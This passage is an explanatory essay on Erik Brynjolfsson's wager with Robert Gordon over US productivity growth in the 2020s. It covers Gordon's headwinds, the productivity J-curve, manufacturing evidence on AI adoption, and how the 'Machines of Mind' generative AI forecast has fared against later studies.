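# Erik Brynjolfsson's case for faster productivity growth: the J-curve, "Machines of Mind" and the bet with Robert Gordon

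## What do Brynjolfsson and Gordon disagree about?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, argues that artificial intelligence will raise US productivity growth well above its 2010s pace, after a delay while businesses learn how to use it. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who wrote *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, expects growth to stay slow. He thinks the rapid growth of the mid-twentieth century came from a group of inventions that could happen only once, and that computers have already produced most of the productivity gains they can. Brynjolfsson has publicly bet Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s.

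### What productivity measures

The bet is about labor productivity, or real output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same workers and equipment produce more than before. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to measured labor and capital combined, captures only the second kind of gain. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from output growth. Because it is what is left over, Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

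Suppose a bakery sells $1,000 of bread for every 20 hours of work, or $50 an hour. The owner buys more ovens of the same kind, which increases the bakery's capital by 6 percent. The same 20 hours now produce $1,020 of bread, so labor productivity has risen by 2 percent, to $51 an hour. To find TFP growth, an economist multiplies the growth of capital by capital's share of income, here one third, and subtracts the result from the growth of labor productivity. Six percent times one third is 2 percent, so TFP has not grown. If the owner had also found a better baking schedule and sold $1,030 of bread, the extra 1 percent would count as TFP growth.

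In practice, new equipment is rarely identical to the old. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, treats capital deepening as largely a side effect of invention, and quotes Evsey Domar's remark that without technical change investment would mean "piling wooden plows on top of wooden plows". On that view, forecasting labor productivity mostly means forecasting innovation and the quality of the workforce.

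Gordon's side of the wager starts from productivity growth of 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, while Brynjolfsson needs more than 1.8 percent to win. An hour of work that produces $100 of output today would produce about $112 after ten years at the slower rate and $120 at the faster one. After thirty years it would produce $139 or $171, a difference of 23 percent. Output per hour doubles in 63 years at 1.1 percent and in 39 years at 1.8 percent.

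### The boom and the slowdown

US labor productivity grew unusually fast from about 1995 to 2004, when businesses were adopting networked computers, and then its growth slowed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) puts average growth at 2.8 percent a year for 1995–2004 and 1.3 percent for 2005–2016. The financial crisis does not explain the drop, since leaving out 2008 and 2009 makes little difference and growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace.

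Estimates of productivity growth in the 2010s vary with the data series used. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's frequent co-author, reports Gordon's figure of 1.1 percent in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, gives about 1.5 percent for the decade. *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon 2018) gives a lower figure than either for 2006–2016.

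| Source | What it covers | Boom, percent a year | Slowdown, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US labor productivity | 2.8 (1995–2004) | 1.3 (2005–2016) |
| Economic Innovation Group | US labor productivity | nearly 3.0 (1995–2004) | about 1.5 (2010s) |
| Gordon, 2014 | Total economy | 2.54 (1996–2004) | 1.33 (2004–2013) |
| Gordon, 2018 | Total economy | 2.38 (1996–2006) | 0.93 (2006–2016) |

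Some of the spread comes from the choice of years, and some from which parts of the economy are counted. Gordon's papers use the total economy, while the bet uses the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three quarters of GDP and excludes farms, general government, nonprofits and households. Official statisticians also revise their estimates of output and hours for years afterwards. None of this casts doubt on the slowdown, but it changes how ambitious Brynjolfsson's prediction looks. A rate of 1.8 percent is 0.7 percentage points above Gordon's figure for the 2010s and only 0.3 points above Syverson's.

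### Gordon's case for slow growth

Gordon's argument starts with the advances of 1870 to 1900, when inventors produced electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, the telephone and much of modern chemistry, and cities began to lay water and sewer pipes. Over the next seventy years, Americans built on these advances with developments such as assembly lines, supermarkets, air conditioning, interstate highways and jet travel. Gordon calculates that output per hour grew 2.36 percent a year from 1891 to 1972 and 1.59 percent a year from 1972 to 2013, a period that includes the computer boom.

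Many of the earlier gains had a natural limit. Once nearly every city home has electricity and running water, few are left to connect. By 1929 there were already 89 motor vehicles for every 100 households. Infant mortality fell from about 20 percent almost to zero in half a century, so it could barely fall further. The move from farm to city could also happen only once.

Gordon argues that computers changed fewer parts of life than earlier inventions did, and that their effects ended sooner. They transformed office work by eliminating retyping, card catalogs and mechanical calculators, but did much less for construction, mining, transport, health care or education. He credits the digital revolution with one decade of fast growth in the United States, from 1996 to 2006, and the earlier inventions with five. In his view, the modern office was complete by about 2005. His example is the economics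 department at Northwestern, which had the same number of staff doing the same jobs in 2013 as in 2002. The fall in the price of computing equipment relative to its performance also slowed, from 15 percent a year in 1998 to almost nothing in 2012.

Gordon also points to "headwinds", his name for forces that hold back living standards regardless of innovation. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon 2012) listed six: demography, education, inequality, globalization, energy and the environment, and debt. Two years later he estimated how much four of them would subtract from the historical 2.0 percent annual growth of output per person: 0.3 percentage points for an aging population that works fewer hours, 0.2 for stagnating education, 0.5 for rising inequality, and 0.2 for the taxes or benefit cuts that public debt will require. He subtracted another 0.6 points for the slower innovation seen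 since 1972, which left growth of 0.2 percent a year, a figure that drew a great deal of commentary.

That figure refers to the disposable income of the bottom 99 percent of Americans, not to productivity. Output per person equals output per hour multiplied by hours per person, and an aging population lowers only the hours. Inequality and debt affect who receives the income. Of the four headwinds, only education acts directly on labor productivity. Better-schooled workers produce more per hour, but average schooling has almost stopped rising. It grew 0.8 percent a year from 1915 to 1980 and 0.3 percent a year from then to 2016. Brynjolfsson could therefore win the bet even with the other three headwinds at full strength.

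Gordon forecasts productivity growth of about 1.3 percent a year for the total economy over the 25 to 40 years after 2007. He starts with the 1.59 percent average since 1972 and subtracts 0.27 points for education. He assumes that the next forty years will bring roughly as much invention as the last forty, but he rejects the idea that productivity growth will accelerate. In the 2018 paper he describes the likely effect of robots and AI as "gradual and evolutionary", and names Brynjolfsson and McAfee among the optimists who expect more. He still held this view in 2025, when he said of AI "It's not going to be a revolution" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*.

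### The modern productivity paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Thirty years later, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson saw the same puzzle with machine learning instead of the personal computer. Their paper is the fullest reply to Gordon's pessimism written before generative AI arrived.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors first argue against projecting recent growth forward. Using US data from 1948 to 2016, they found that average labor productivity growth over ten years barely predicts average growth over the following ten. One extra percentage point of growth in one decade is associated with less than a tenth of a point in the next, and the earlier decade explains under 1 percent of the variation in the later one. Forecasters who extrapolated from recent growth would have missed the slump after 1970 and the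 boom after 1990.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the regressions' 50 observations come from overlapping ten-year windows, and the period contains fewer than seven separate decades. With so little data, the regressions could easily miss a moderate tendency for slow growth to persist. The finding doesn't support optimism either, since if past growth doesn't predict future growth, it doesn't predict a boom. The paper acknowledges this and turns to what the technology might do.

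Their examples are deliberately modest. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of US drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, the private economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Labor productivity would rise 1.7 percent, or 0.17 points a year over a decade. If AI replaced 60 percent of the 2.2 million people in call centers, productivity would rise by about 1 percent, or 0.1 points a year. Together these add about 0.27 points a year, less than half of the 0.7-point gap between 1.1 and 1.8 percent, so most of the increase would have to come from uses that nobody has yet listed.

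Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider four explanations for why a technology as promising as AI had not shown up in the productivity statistics. The simplest is that the hopes for it are false, as some earlier hopes for technology were. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve artificial intelligence within a generation. They concede that AI could disappoint again but think it is too early to say that it will.

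Mismeasurement is another possible explanation for the slowdown, because smartphones and free online services provide many benefits that GDP leaves out. The two camps largely agree that it is not the main one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, using different methods and data, which found that mismeasurement could not account for most of the slowdown. They add that GDP missed many benefits of earlier inventions too. Gordon makes the same point, citing washing machines and the replacement of horses by cars. He also doubts the timing, since measurement would need to have got worse after 1970, better after 1996 and worse again after 2006 to fit the productivity record.

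The gains might also exist but go to a few firms, which waste much of them fighting over who gets the most. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. The gap between leading firms and average ones had also widened. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find this evidence suggestive, but they doubt that the waste could be large enough to cancel out the benefits.

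They prefer the fourth explanation, implementation lags, largely because it allows both the technologists and the statisticians to be right. They argue that AI is a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computers did. Such a technology takes a long time to raise productivity because firms have to accumulate enough of it to matter and develop what goes with it, such as new processes, skills and ways of organizing work. This takes longer when the technology can change more.

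Electricity is the standard precedent for a new technology whose large productivity gains came late. About thirty years after the move to modern alternating current began, at least half of US factories still had no electric power. Early adopters mostly used it to run their existing machinery at lower cost. The large gains came when managers replaced the central power source with a separate motor for each machine, which let them arrange the floor around the flow of materials and made efficient assembly lines possible. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the surge in manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

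Computers followed a similar course. They did not reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2003 that the productivity benefits of a firm's computer spending kept growing for about seven years. Companies that installed large planning systems typically spent several times as much on training and on redesigning their processes as on hardware and software.

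The national figures for the two eras also follow a similar pattern. In each, about 25 years of slow growth preceded a fast decade, 1915–1924 and 1995–2004, and then growth slowed. In the earlier era growth picked up again, to 2.7 percent a year between 1933 and 1940, and the authors suggest that AI could bring a similar second wave, though they say this is not guaranteed. The precedent is a single case, and the 1933–1940 revival coincided with recovery from the Great Depression, so it is hard to attribute the faster growth to electric motors and engines alone.

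The lag between investment and results also varies among the precedents, which matters because the bet ends in 2029. If the lag is seven years, firms that invested in AI early in the 2020s should show results before the decade ends, but if it is thirty, Brynjolfsson could lose the bet even if he is right about AI.

### Gordon's answer on lags

Gordon accepts that productivity gains can lag behind investment. Spending on computers fell along with the stock market between 2000 and 2002, yet productivity kept growing quickly until early 2004. Gordon finds Brynjolfsson's explanation convincing, that firms were still learning to use what they had bought. For example, airport check-in kiosks used technology from the late 1990s but appeared only between 2001 and 2004. But this lag lasted only a few years at the end of a boom, and Gordon sees no reason to infer from it that productivity will grow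 faster in the coming decades.

Gordon has also disputed the comparison between computers and electricity since the dot-com boom. Electric lights and motors spread slowly because the first ones were expensive and worked badly. He argued that computers were reliable from the start and brought their biggest benefits early, with diminishing returns after that. The first word processors saved hours of retyping, but later, faster versions saved little more because people typed no faster. Commercial computers also date from 1951, so if their main effect is still to come, it has already been delayed for decades.

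Gordon extends this reasoning to AI. He writes that automated phone lines and Amazon's book recommendations were already AI, and that AI had been replacing workers for at least two decades without any visible jump in productivity. If so, AI is a late stage of the computer revolution and most of its lag is over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues date the start of the lag much later, to the advances in machine learning of the 2010s.

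Much of the disagreement depends on that starting date, and history cannot settle it. Gordon's examples from 2018 are a poor guide to systems that write software and hold conversations, and Syverson still considered AI "plausibly the newest general purpose technology" in 2026. But unless someone specifies how long the lag should last, slow growth is as consistent with the lag argument as with false hopes. Gordon complained in 2014 that the optimists gave neither time horizons nor specific numbers. Brynjolfsson has since given both, by betting Gordon that productivity will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year through the end of 2029.

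## How does the productivity J-curve work, and does the evidence support it?

The lag argument explains why the benefits of a new technology might come late. The productivity J-curve adds the claim that official statistics understate productivity growth while firms prepare to use the technology, and overstate it later. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson built a model of this and used it to correct the US figures. In 2021 they published a revised version with smaller corrections.

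### A missing output, then a missing input

Suppose a retailer starts selling online. For months its staff reorganize the warehouse, learn new procedures and teach customers to order from a website. This work builds intangible capital that will be useful for years, but national accounts don't count most investment of this kind as output. Statisticians see the same people and equipment producing less, so they record a fall in TFP. Once the new system works, sales rise without any visible increase in labor or equipment. Statisticians don't count the intangible capital as an input, so they credit the extra sales to TFP growth. Brynjolfsson calls the first period the investment phase and the second the harvest phase.

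This can happen even if true TFP never changes. For example, suppose an economy normally produces 100 units of output. In year 1 it moves work worth 4 units into building intangible capital, so statisticians count only 96. In year 2 the investment stops, everyone returns to ordinary production, and the new capital adds 1 unit a year.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 96 | 101 | 101 |
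| Uncounted investment | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Output from the new capital | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Measured TFP growth | – | −4.0% | +5.2% | 0% |
| True TFP growth | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In year 1 the economy still produces 100 units, but 4 of them are intangible. In year 2 it produces 101 because it has more capital, though it uses its capital and labor no more efficiently. Of the 5-unit rebound in measured output, 4 units come from people going back to their usual work. By year 3 measured growth is correct again, but the measured level of TFP stays 1 percent too high for as long as the new capital lasts.

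A similar distortion affects labor productivity, which the bet is about. If hours stay constant, official output per hour falls 4 percent and then rises 5.2 percent, while true output per hour rises 1 percent over the two years. If the whole cycle falls within the 2020s, the dip and the rebound largely cancel out. But if the dip came in the 2010s and the rebound comes in the 2020s, only the rebound counts toward the bet, which helps Brynjolfsson.

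### The formula

The 2018 paper expresses the error in measured TFP growth as the difference between two terms:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth ≈ (rK/Y) × g<sub>K</sub> − (zI/Y) × g<sub>I</sub>

Here Y is measured output, K is the stock of intangible capital, and r is what one unit of that capital earns in a year, so rK/Y is the income from intangible capital as a share of output. I is the amount of new intangible capital that firms invest in during the year and z is the price of one unit, so zI/Y is intangible investment as a share of output. The stock grows at rate g<sub>K</sub> and investment at rate g<sub>I</sub>. The first term is the effect of leaving intangible capital out of the inputs, which makes measured growth too high. The second is the effect of leaving intangible investment out of output, which makes measured growth too low.

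Multiplying a share by a growth rate gives the change as a fraction of the previous year's output, so the formula is easy to check against the example. In year 1, the new capital produces nothing yet and investment rises by 4, so the error is 0 − 4/100, or −4 percent. In year 2, the capital adds 1 and investment falls by 4, so the error is 1/96 + 4/96, or 5.2 percent.

Early in the life of a general purpose technology, investment grows very fast from almost nothing while the stock is still small. The second term is then larger, and official figures understate TFP growth. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps growing, so the first term becomes larger and official figures overstate TFP growth. In the long run, investment and the stock grow at the same rate. In the version that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors apply to data, the two terms have equal weights, so they then cancel out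 and the error disappears.

Hidden investment can therefore be large without distorting measured productivity growth, because the error comes from changes in the pace of investment. An economy that put a tenth of its effort into intangibles every year could still have accurate growth figures.

### Estimating hidden capital from stock prices

To use the formula, the authors needed to know how much intangible capital firms were building, which they inferred from stock market values. Suppose a company owns computers worth $1 million and has spent $9 million on training staff and redesigning its work around them. Its balance sheet shows only the computers, but investors who expect the training and redesign to pay off should value the two together at about $10 million. If companies with an extra dollar of computers are typically worth an extra $10, the other $9 is an estimate of the accompanying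 intangible capital.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first tried this on research and development, using about 665,000 observations of listed US companies from 1961 to 2017. An extra dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly one extra dollar of market value, as it should be if the method works. An extra dollar of R&D capital was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98 of extra market value, depending on what else the regression controlled for. This implies one or two dollars of hidden capital for every dollar of R&D capital. Correcting for this hidden capital barely changes TFP growth, because firms have invested in R&D at a steady pace for decades.

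The authors had no comparable company data for software and hardware, so they relied on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. It found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value (standard error about $4). They used $10 for their main estimates. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a conference presentation by Syverson (2022), gives the resulting corrections for each asset.

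| Asset | Market value per dollar of asset | Corrected TFP level in 2016, relative to the official level |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | About $2 to $3 (estimated) | Almost the same |
| Computer hardware | $10 (assumed) | 3.7 percent higher |
| Software | $10 (assumed) | 12.4 percent higher |

Hardware had already reached the second half of its J-curve. Hardware investment had slowed so much that official figures overstated TFP growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016, according to the 2018 paper. Software was at an earlier stage, since spending on it was still growing quickly.

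AI was too new to have much effect on measured growth. The 2018 paper noted that US GDP had grown 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, which amounted to $107 billion in 2017. Companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so hidden investment of $2.70 to $4.10 for each recorded dollar would have filled the gap. The authors thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI spending was much lower. Even for 2017, the comparison overstates AI's effect, because by the paper's own formula a constant $107 billion of hidden investment lowers measured growth only in the year it first appears. To lower growth by 0.55 points every year, hidden investment would have to increase by about $107 billion every year.

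By 2022 AI spending was larger, and Syverson estimated that hidden AI investment might be worth 0.4 percent of GDP in Australia, where he presented the estimate. He assumed $5 of intangibles for each dollar spent on AI. He still thought AI investment before 2020 was too small to have affected national figures.

### Can the J-curve explain the slowdown?

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found that correcting for the intangibles that go with software and hardware raised TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The 2018 version put these gaps at 15.9 and 22 percent, so the revision cut both by more than a quarter.

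The correction raises growth after 2004 only by as much as the gap widened. Dividing 1.159 by 1.113 gives 1.041, so corrected TFP grew about 4 percent more than official TFP over those thirteen years, or 0.3 percentage points a year. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 points. If the correction applied only to the later period, it would explain about a quarter of the slowdown.

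But the correction also raises growth during the boom, when firms were investing heavily in computers and software. In the 2018 estimates, it raises annual growth from 1.63 to 2.53 percent in 1995–2004, but only from 0.40 to 0.85 percent in 2005–2017. The slowdown therefore grows from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points. The smaller 2021 correction probably also deepens the slowdown. It does so if more than about 3 percentage points of the 11.3 percent gap opened during the boom, and most of the software investment that caused the gap began in the 1990s. Syverson confirmed in a 2022 presentation that the implied slowdown is larger, at least through 2018.

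The J-curve is therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown after 2004, though it is often cited as one. It is better evidence that the US economy has built up a large stock of capital that official statistics miss. That doesn't necessarily mean productivity will grow faster, since much of this capital dates from the computer boom and has been in use for years.

### How reliable are the market values?

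The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. The estimated value of R&D capital varied considerably from year to year along with the stock market, and it seems unlikely that companies' real intangible capital changed that quickly. A company that faces little competition may also be worth much more than its recorded assets because it can charge high prices, and the regressions could count some of the expected profits as intangible capital.

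The assumption of $10 per dollar of computers and software matters even more. The correction to growth is proportional to the amount above $1, so a value of $5 gives four ninths of the correction and a value of $2 gives one ninth. TFP in 2017 would then be about 7 percent or less than 2 percent above the official level, instead of 15.9 percent. Given the standard error in the 2002 study, $5 is well within the range of reasonable estimates. The authors also keep the value constant over time. If firms needed more intangible capital per dollar of software after 2004 than before, the J-curve would explain more of the slowdown than the authors found, but they had no data to test this.

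Part of the extra market value may reflect adjustment costs rather than intangible capital in the ordinary sense. Installing new equipment disrupts production, so a company that has already been through the disruption is worth more than one that has just bought the same machines. The model combines these costs with intangible investment because researchers cannot separate the two using stock prices. Finding out what happens during the dip requires looking inside firms.

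### The dip in American factories

The most detailed evidence comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, which Brynjolfsson coauthored. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI, including machine vision, AI-enabled robots and forecasting systems. One dataset covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, which on average had 170 workers and were 29 years old. The other follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and then tracks their growth until 2021. After weighting the survey to represent all US manufacturing plants, they estimated that 23 percent used AI in 2021. The data predate ChatGPT, so the results do not cover generative AI.

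The study measures AI use with an index and reports the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. Three comparisons found lower productivity among users:

- Plants that used more AI in 2021 had 1.3 percent lower TFP than similar plants, after accounting for their size, industry, equipment, management and other technology.
- Firms that adopted more AI between 2012 and 2017 saw their productivity fall by about 2 percent relative to other firms.
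- An estimate designed to isolate the effect of AI itself found a 44 percent fall in TFP.

The authors derived the last figure by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. They reasoned that such expertise affects whether a plant adopts AI but has little other effect on how well it runs. Plants without the barrier scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher on the AI index, but their output was about 6 percent lower for a given number of workers. The method attributes this whole difference in output to AI and then scales it up about twelvefold, to match a full standard deviation on the index. The effect of any other difference between the two groups would be scaled up as well.

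McElheran and colleagues checked for this by looking at small-batch custom workshops and firms with a single plant. In both groups, expertise made no significant difference to AI use or to productivity, as they would expect if expertise affected productivity only through AI. They also stress that the 44 percent applies to marginal adopters, about 3 percent of the sample, which had less digital data than other plants and were less likely to share a site with their headquarters. AI seems unlikely to cut a typical factory's productivity by almost half, so the size of any one estimate is less convincing than the fact that all three methods showed a loss.

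The evidence for the upward part of the curve is weaker. Among firms that survived until 2021, those using one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had grown faster over the next four years, by 0.8 percent in employment, 0.5 percent in revenue and 0.3 percent in labor productivity. The earlier productivity loss was about 2 percent, which suggests that the average adopter had recovered less than a fifth of it, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different measures of productivity. The authors did not know exactly when each firm adopted AI and could not tell when the gains would exceed the losses. They also warn that the long-term results probably look too good because firms that failed are left out.

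Younger firms did much better. The youngest gained close to 2 percent in labor productivity over the four years, and older firms gained less. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also had smaller initial losses. AI may also help plants that don't use it. The study estimates that such plants were about 40 percent more productive when other plants in the same firm had adopted AI. That figure relies on the same survey question about expertise, so it deserves similar caution.

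### Lost output or hidden investment?

In the J-curve model, the dip is an error in the statistics, because firms produce as much as before but part of their output is an asset that isn't counted. But the manufacturing study found that much of the dip was real. Plants that adopted AI accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforce. Older plants also abandoned some of their management routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The authors calculate that the loss of these routines alone could explain about half of the productivity loss at plants more than 25 years old.

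These plants were losing intangible capital as well as building it. Decades of experience had gone into their routines, and the new systems made some of that experience less useful. McElheran and colleagues interpret the early losses as an investment, which they can be if people at the plant learn something from the disruption that later brings gains. But people there may also learn little, and the statistics look the same in both cases until the gains appear or fail to appear.

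A real dip in productivity and a mismeasured one have the same immediate effect on the bet, because both reduce official output per hour. But if the missing output is unmeasured capital, there is a specific reason to expect higher output later. If production was actually lost, growth will rebound when the disruption ends, though productivity may only return to where it started.

### Could the evidence prove it wrong?

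The J-curve is easier to test than the general claim that new technologies take time, because it requires investment to grow faster than the existing stock. It correctly implies that R&D, where this is not happening, should cause almost no distortion. The 2018 paper also proposes that if investing in a new technology does not create significant intangible capital, it is not a general purpose technology, at least at that point. Researchers could test AI this way by checking whether companies' AI spending raises their market value by much more than its cost, though investors could be wrong about that value.

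Like the lag argument, the model does not specify how long the wait should be. The authors' historical examples include half a century of stagnant wages during the British industrial revolution. A technology can also go through the cycle more than once. In the 2018 estimates, software caused official figures to understate growth in the late 1990s. The figures were almost accurate in 2010 but understated growth again, by 0.86 percentage points a year, at the end of 2016. A believer in the J-curve could therefore attribute a disappointing decade to a new round of investment, and that explanation could be correct.

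The manufacturing study suggests that four years is too short for the gains to appear at most established firms, at least with the AI of the late 2010s. Brynjolfsson's 2026 claim that the harvest phase has begun is more specific than the model, and a return to slow growth in the next few years would be evidence against that claim.

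## What did "Machines of Mind" forecast for generative AI, and how has the forecast held up?

The factories in the manufacturing study adopted AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Six months later, Brynjolfsson and two other economists, Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution and Anton Korinek, published a forecast for generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images on request. *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) argued that generative AI would greatly raise productivity because it speeds up cognitive work, which dominates the US economy. One of the three had done a week's worth of research in a morning with ChatGPT, and they expected millions of knowledge workers to see similar changes "within a few years, if not sooner".

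### The two channels

The first part of the forecast is a one-time rise in the level of output. If workers in one part of a competitive economy become more productive, total output rises by their gain multiplied by that part's share of the economy, a result known as Hulten's theorem. "Machines of Mind" assumes that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive over a decade or two, and that cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of value added. Multiplying the two gives an 18 percent rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate.

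The second part, which "Machines of Mind" considers more important in the long run, is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Cognitive workers also make discoveries and bring new products and methods into use. The paper reasons that if AI makes this work 20 percent more productive, productivity will grow 20 percent faster, at 2.4 percent a year instead of 2 percent. After ten years output would be only about 4 percent higher than otherwise, but the gap would keep widening.

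The piece also includes a chart in which the two effects together nearly double output in twenty years, starting from productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year. For the chart, the authors add a full percentage point to annual growth, although a 20 percent boost to 1.5 percent is only 0.3 points. That choice makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Rise in productivity over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1.5 percent a year, no AI effect | 35% |
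| Adding the 18 percent rise in level | 59% |
| Adding the rise in level and 0.3 points of growth | 69% |
| Adding the rise in level and 1 point of growth | 93% |

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists "Machines of Mind" as predicting 2.8 points of extra growth a year. That matches the paper's chart, which shows about 1.8 points from the first channel and 1 from the second. The calculation in the text implies closer to 2 points if the 18 percent gain comes within ten years, and closer to 1 if it takes twenty.

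"Machines of Mind" calls its numbers illustrative, and the first channel depends mostly on the 30 percent. That figure is an average over all cognitive work, including work by people who rarely use AI, so it reflects both how much AI helps and how widely people use it. If every cognitive worker became 14 percent more productive, as in the main workplace study of the time, output would rise by about 8 percent, or about 4 percent if only half of them did.

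The 60 percent is closer to cognitive workers' share of wages than to their share of GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts cognitive occupations at 62 percent of employment and labor's share of income at 60 percent, which makes cognitive labor about 37 percent of GDP. On those figures, a 30 percent gain in cognitive workers' productivity raises total factor productivity by 11 percent. Labor productivity could still rise by about 18 percent, but only after firms buy the extra equipment that more productive workers make worthwhile.

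### Adoption, measurement and distribution

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek did not expect the gains immediately, citing the J-curve, small firms without the right skills, worries about job losses, and regulation in medicine, finance and law. But they also pointed out that users need no new hardware for generative AI and can instruct it in ordinary language, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. These are good reasons to expect people to try AI quickly, but weaker reasons to expect firms to reorganize around it quickly, and reorganizing was the slow part with electricity.

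"Machines of Mind" also warns of "silent productivity growth". Statisticians sometimes estimate the output of cognitive work by assuming that it is proportional to hours worked, so their figures can't show a productivity gain. An economist who uses AI to write deeper analyses may help readers without adding anything to GDP. This concern is reasonable, but like the lag argument, it makes the forecast harder to test.

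"Machines of Mind" was much less confident about how the gains would be distributed. It cited an estimate that 49 percent of workers could eventually have half or more of their tasks performed by AI, and noted that many of the best-paid jobs were among those affected. AI could help people who struggle with writing or math get better jobs, or companies could use it to eliminate jobs or make them less skilled. The paper expected workers who lost their jobs to find others, so the effects would appear more in wages than in unemployment.

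### The experiments behind the forecast

The piece relied on a handful of early studies:

- **Programming:** Researchers asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took about 56 percent less time.
- **Writing:** Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. It cut the time they needed by about 40 percent and improved the quality of their work.
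- **Customer service:** Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, and the least experienced gained over 30 percent.

The first two studies were randomized, but they used short, self-contained tasks that suit AI. The third followed a real workplace over many months, but it covered only one job at one company, where managers can easily count the output. Korinek had also estimated that language models could make economists 10 to 20 percent more productive, but he based this on his own judgment of 25 example uses.

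### What later studies found

Later trials mostly confirmed that AI speeds up particular tasks. In experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers at three companies, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that access to Copilot increased the number of tasks developers completed by about 26 percent. Korinek and his coauthors, drawing on evidence from field trials and leading firms, assume gains of 35 to 57 percent in mid-2026 on the tasks people use AI for.

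One exception is a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The trial was small and coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. But the programmers' mistaken belief is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

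Effects on whole jobs and companies have been harder to find. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to administrative records for 2023 and 2024. Workers who used generative AI reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings.

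Limited use explains much of the contrast. Baily and the same coauthors report in their 2026 review article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, that half of US workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. About 17 percent of firms in a representative Census Bureau survey used AI in March 2026, compared with 88 percent in a McKinsey survey dominated by large corporations. The 2023 prediction about millions of knowledge workers looks right if it means that millions use AI every day, but few of them seem to do a week's work in a morning.

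### One formula, two answers

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used Hulten's theorem to reach a much lower forecast than Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel then put different numbers into the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrived at a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

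| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of the value of exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
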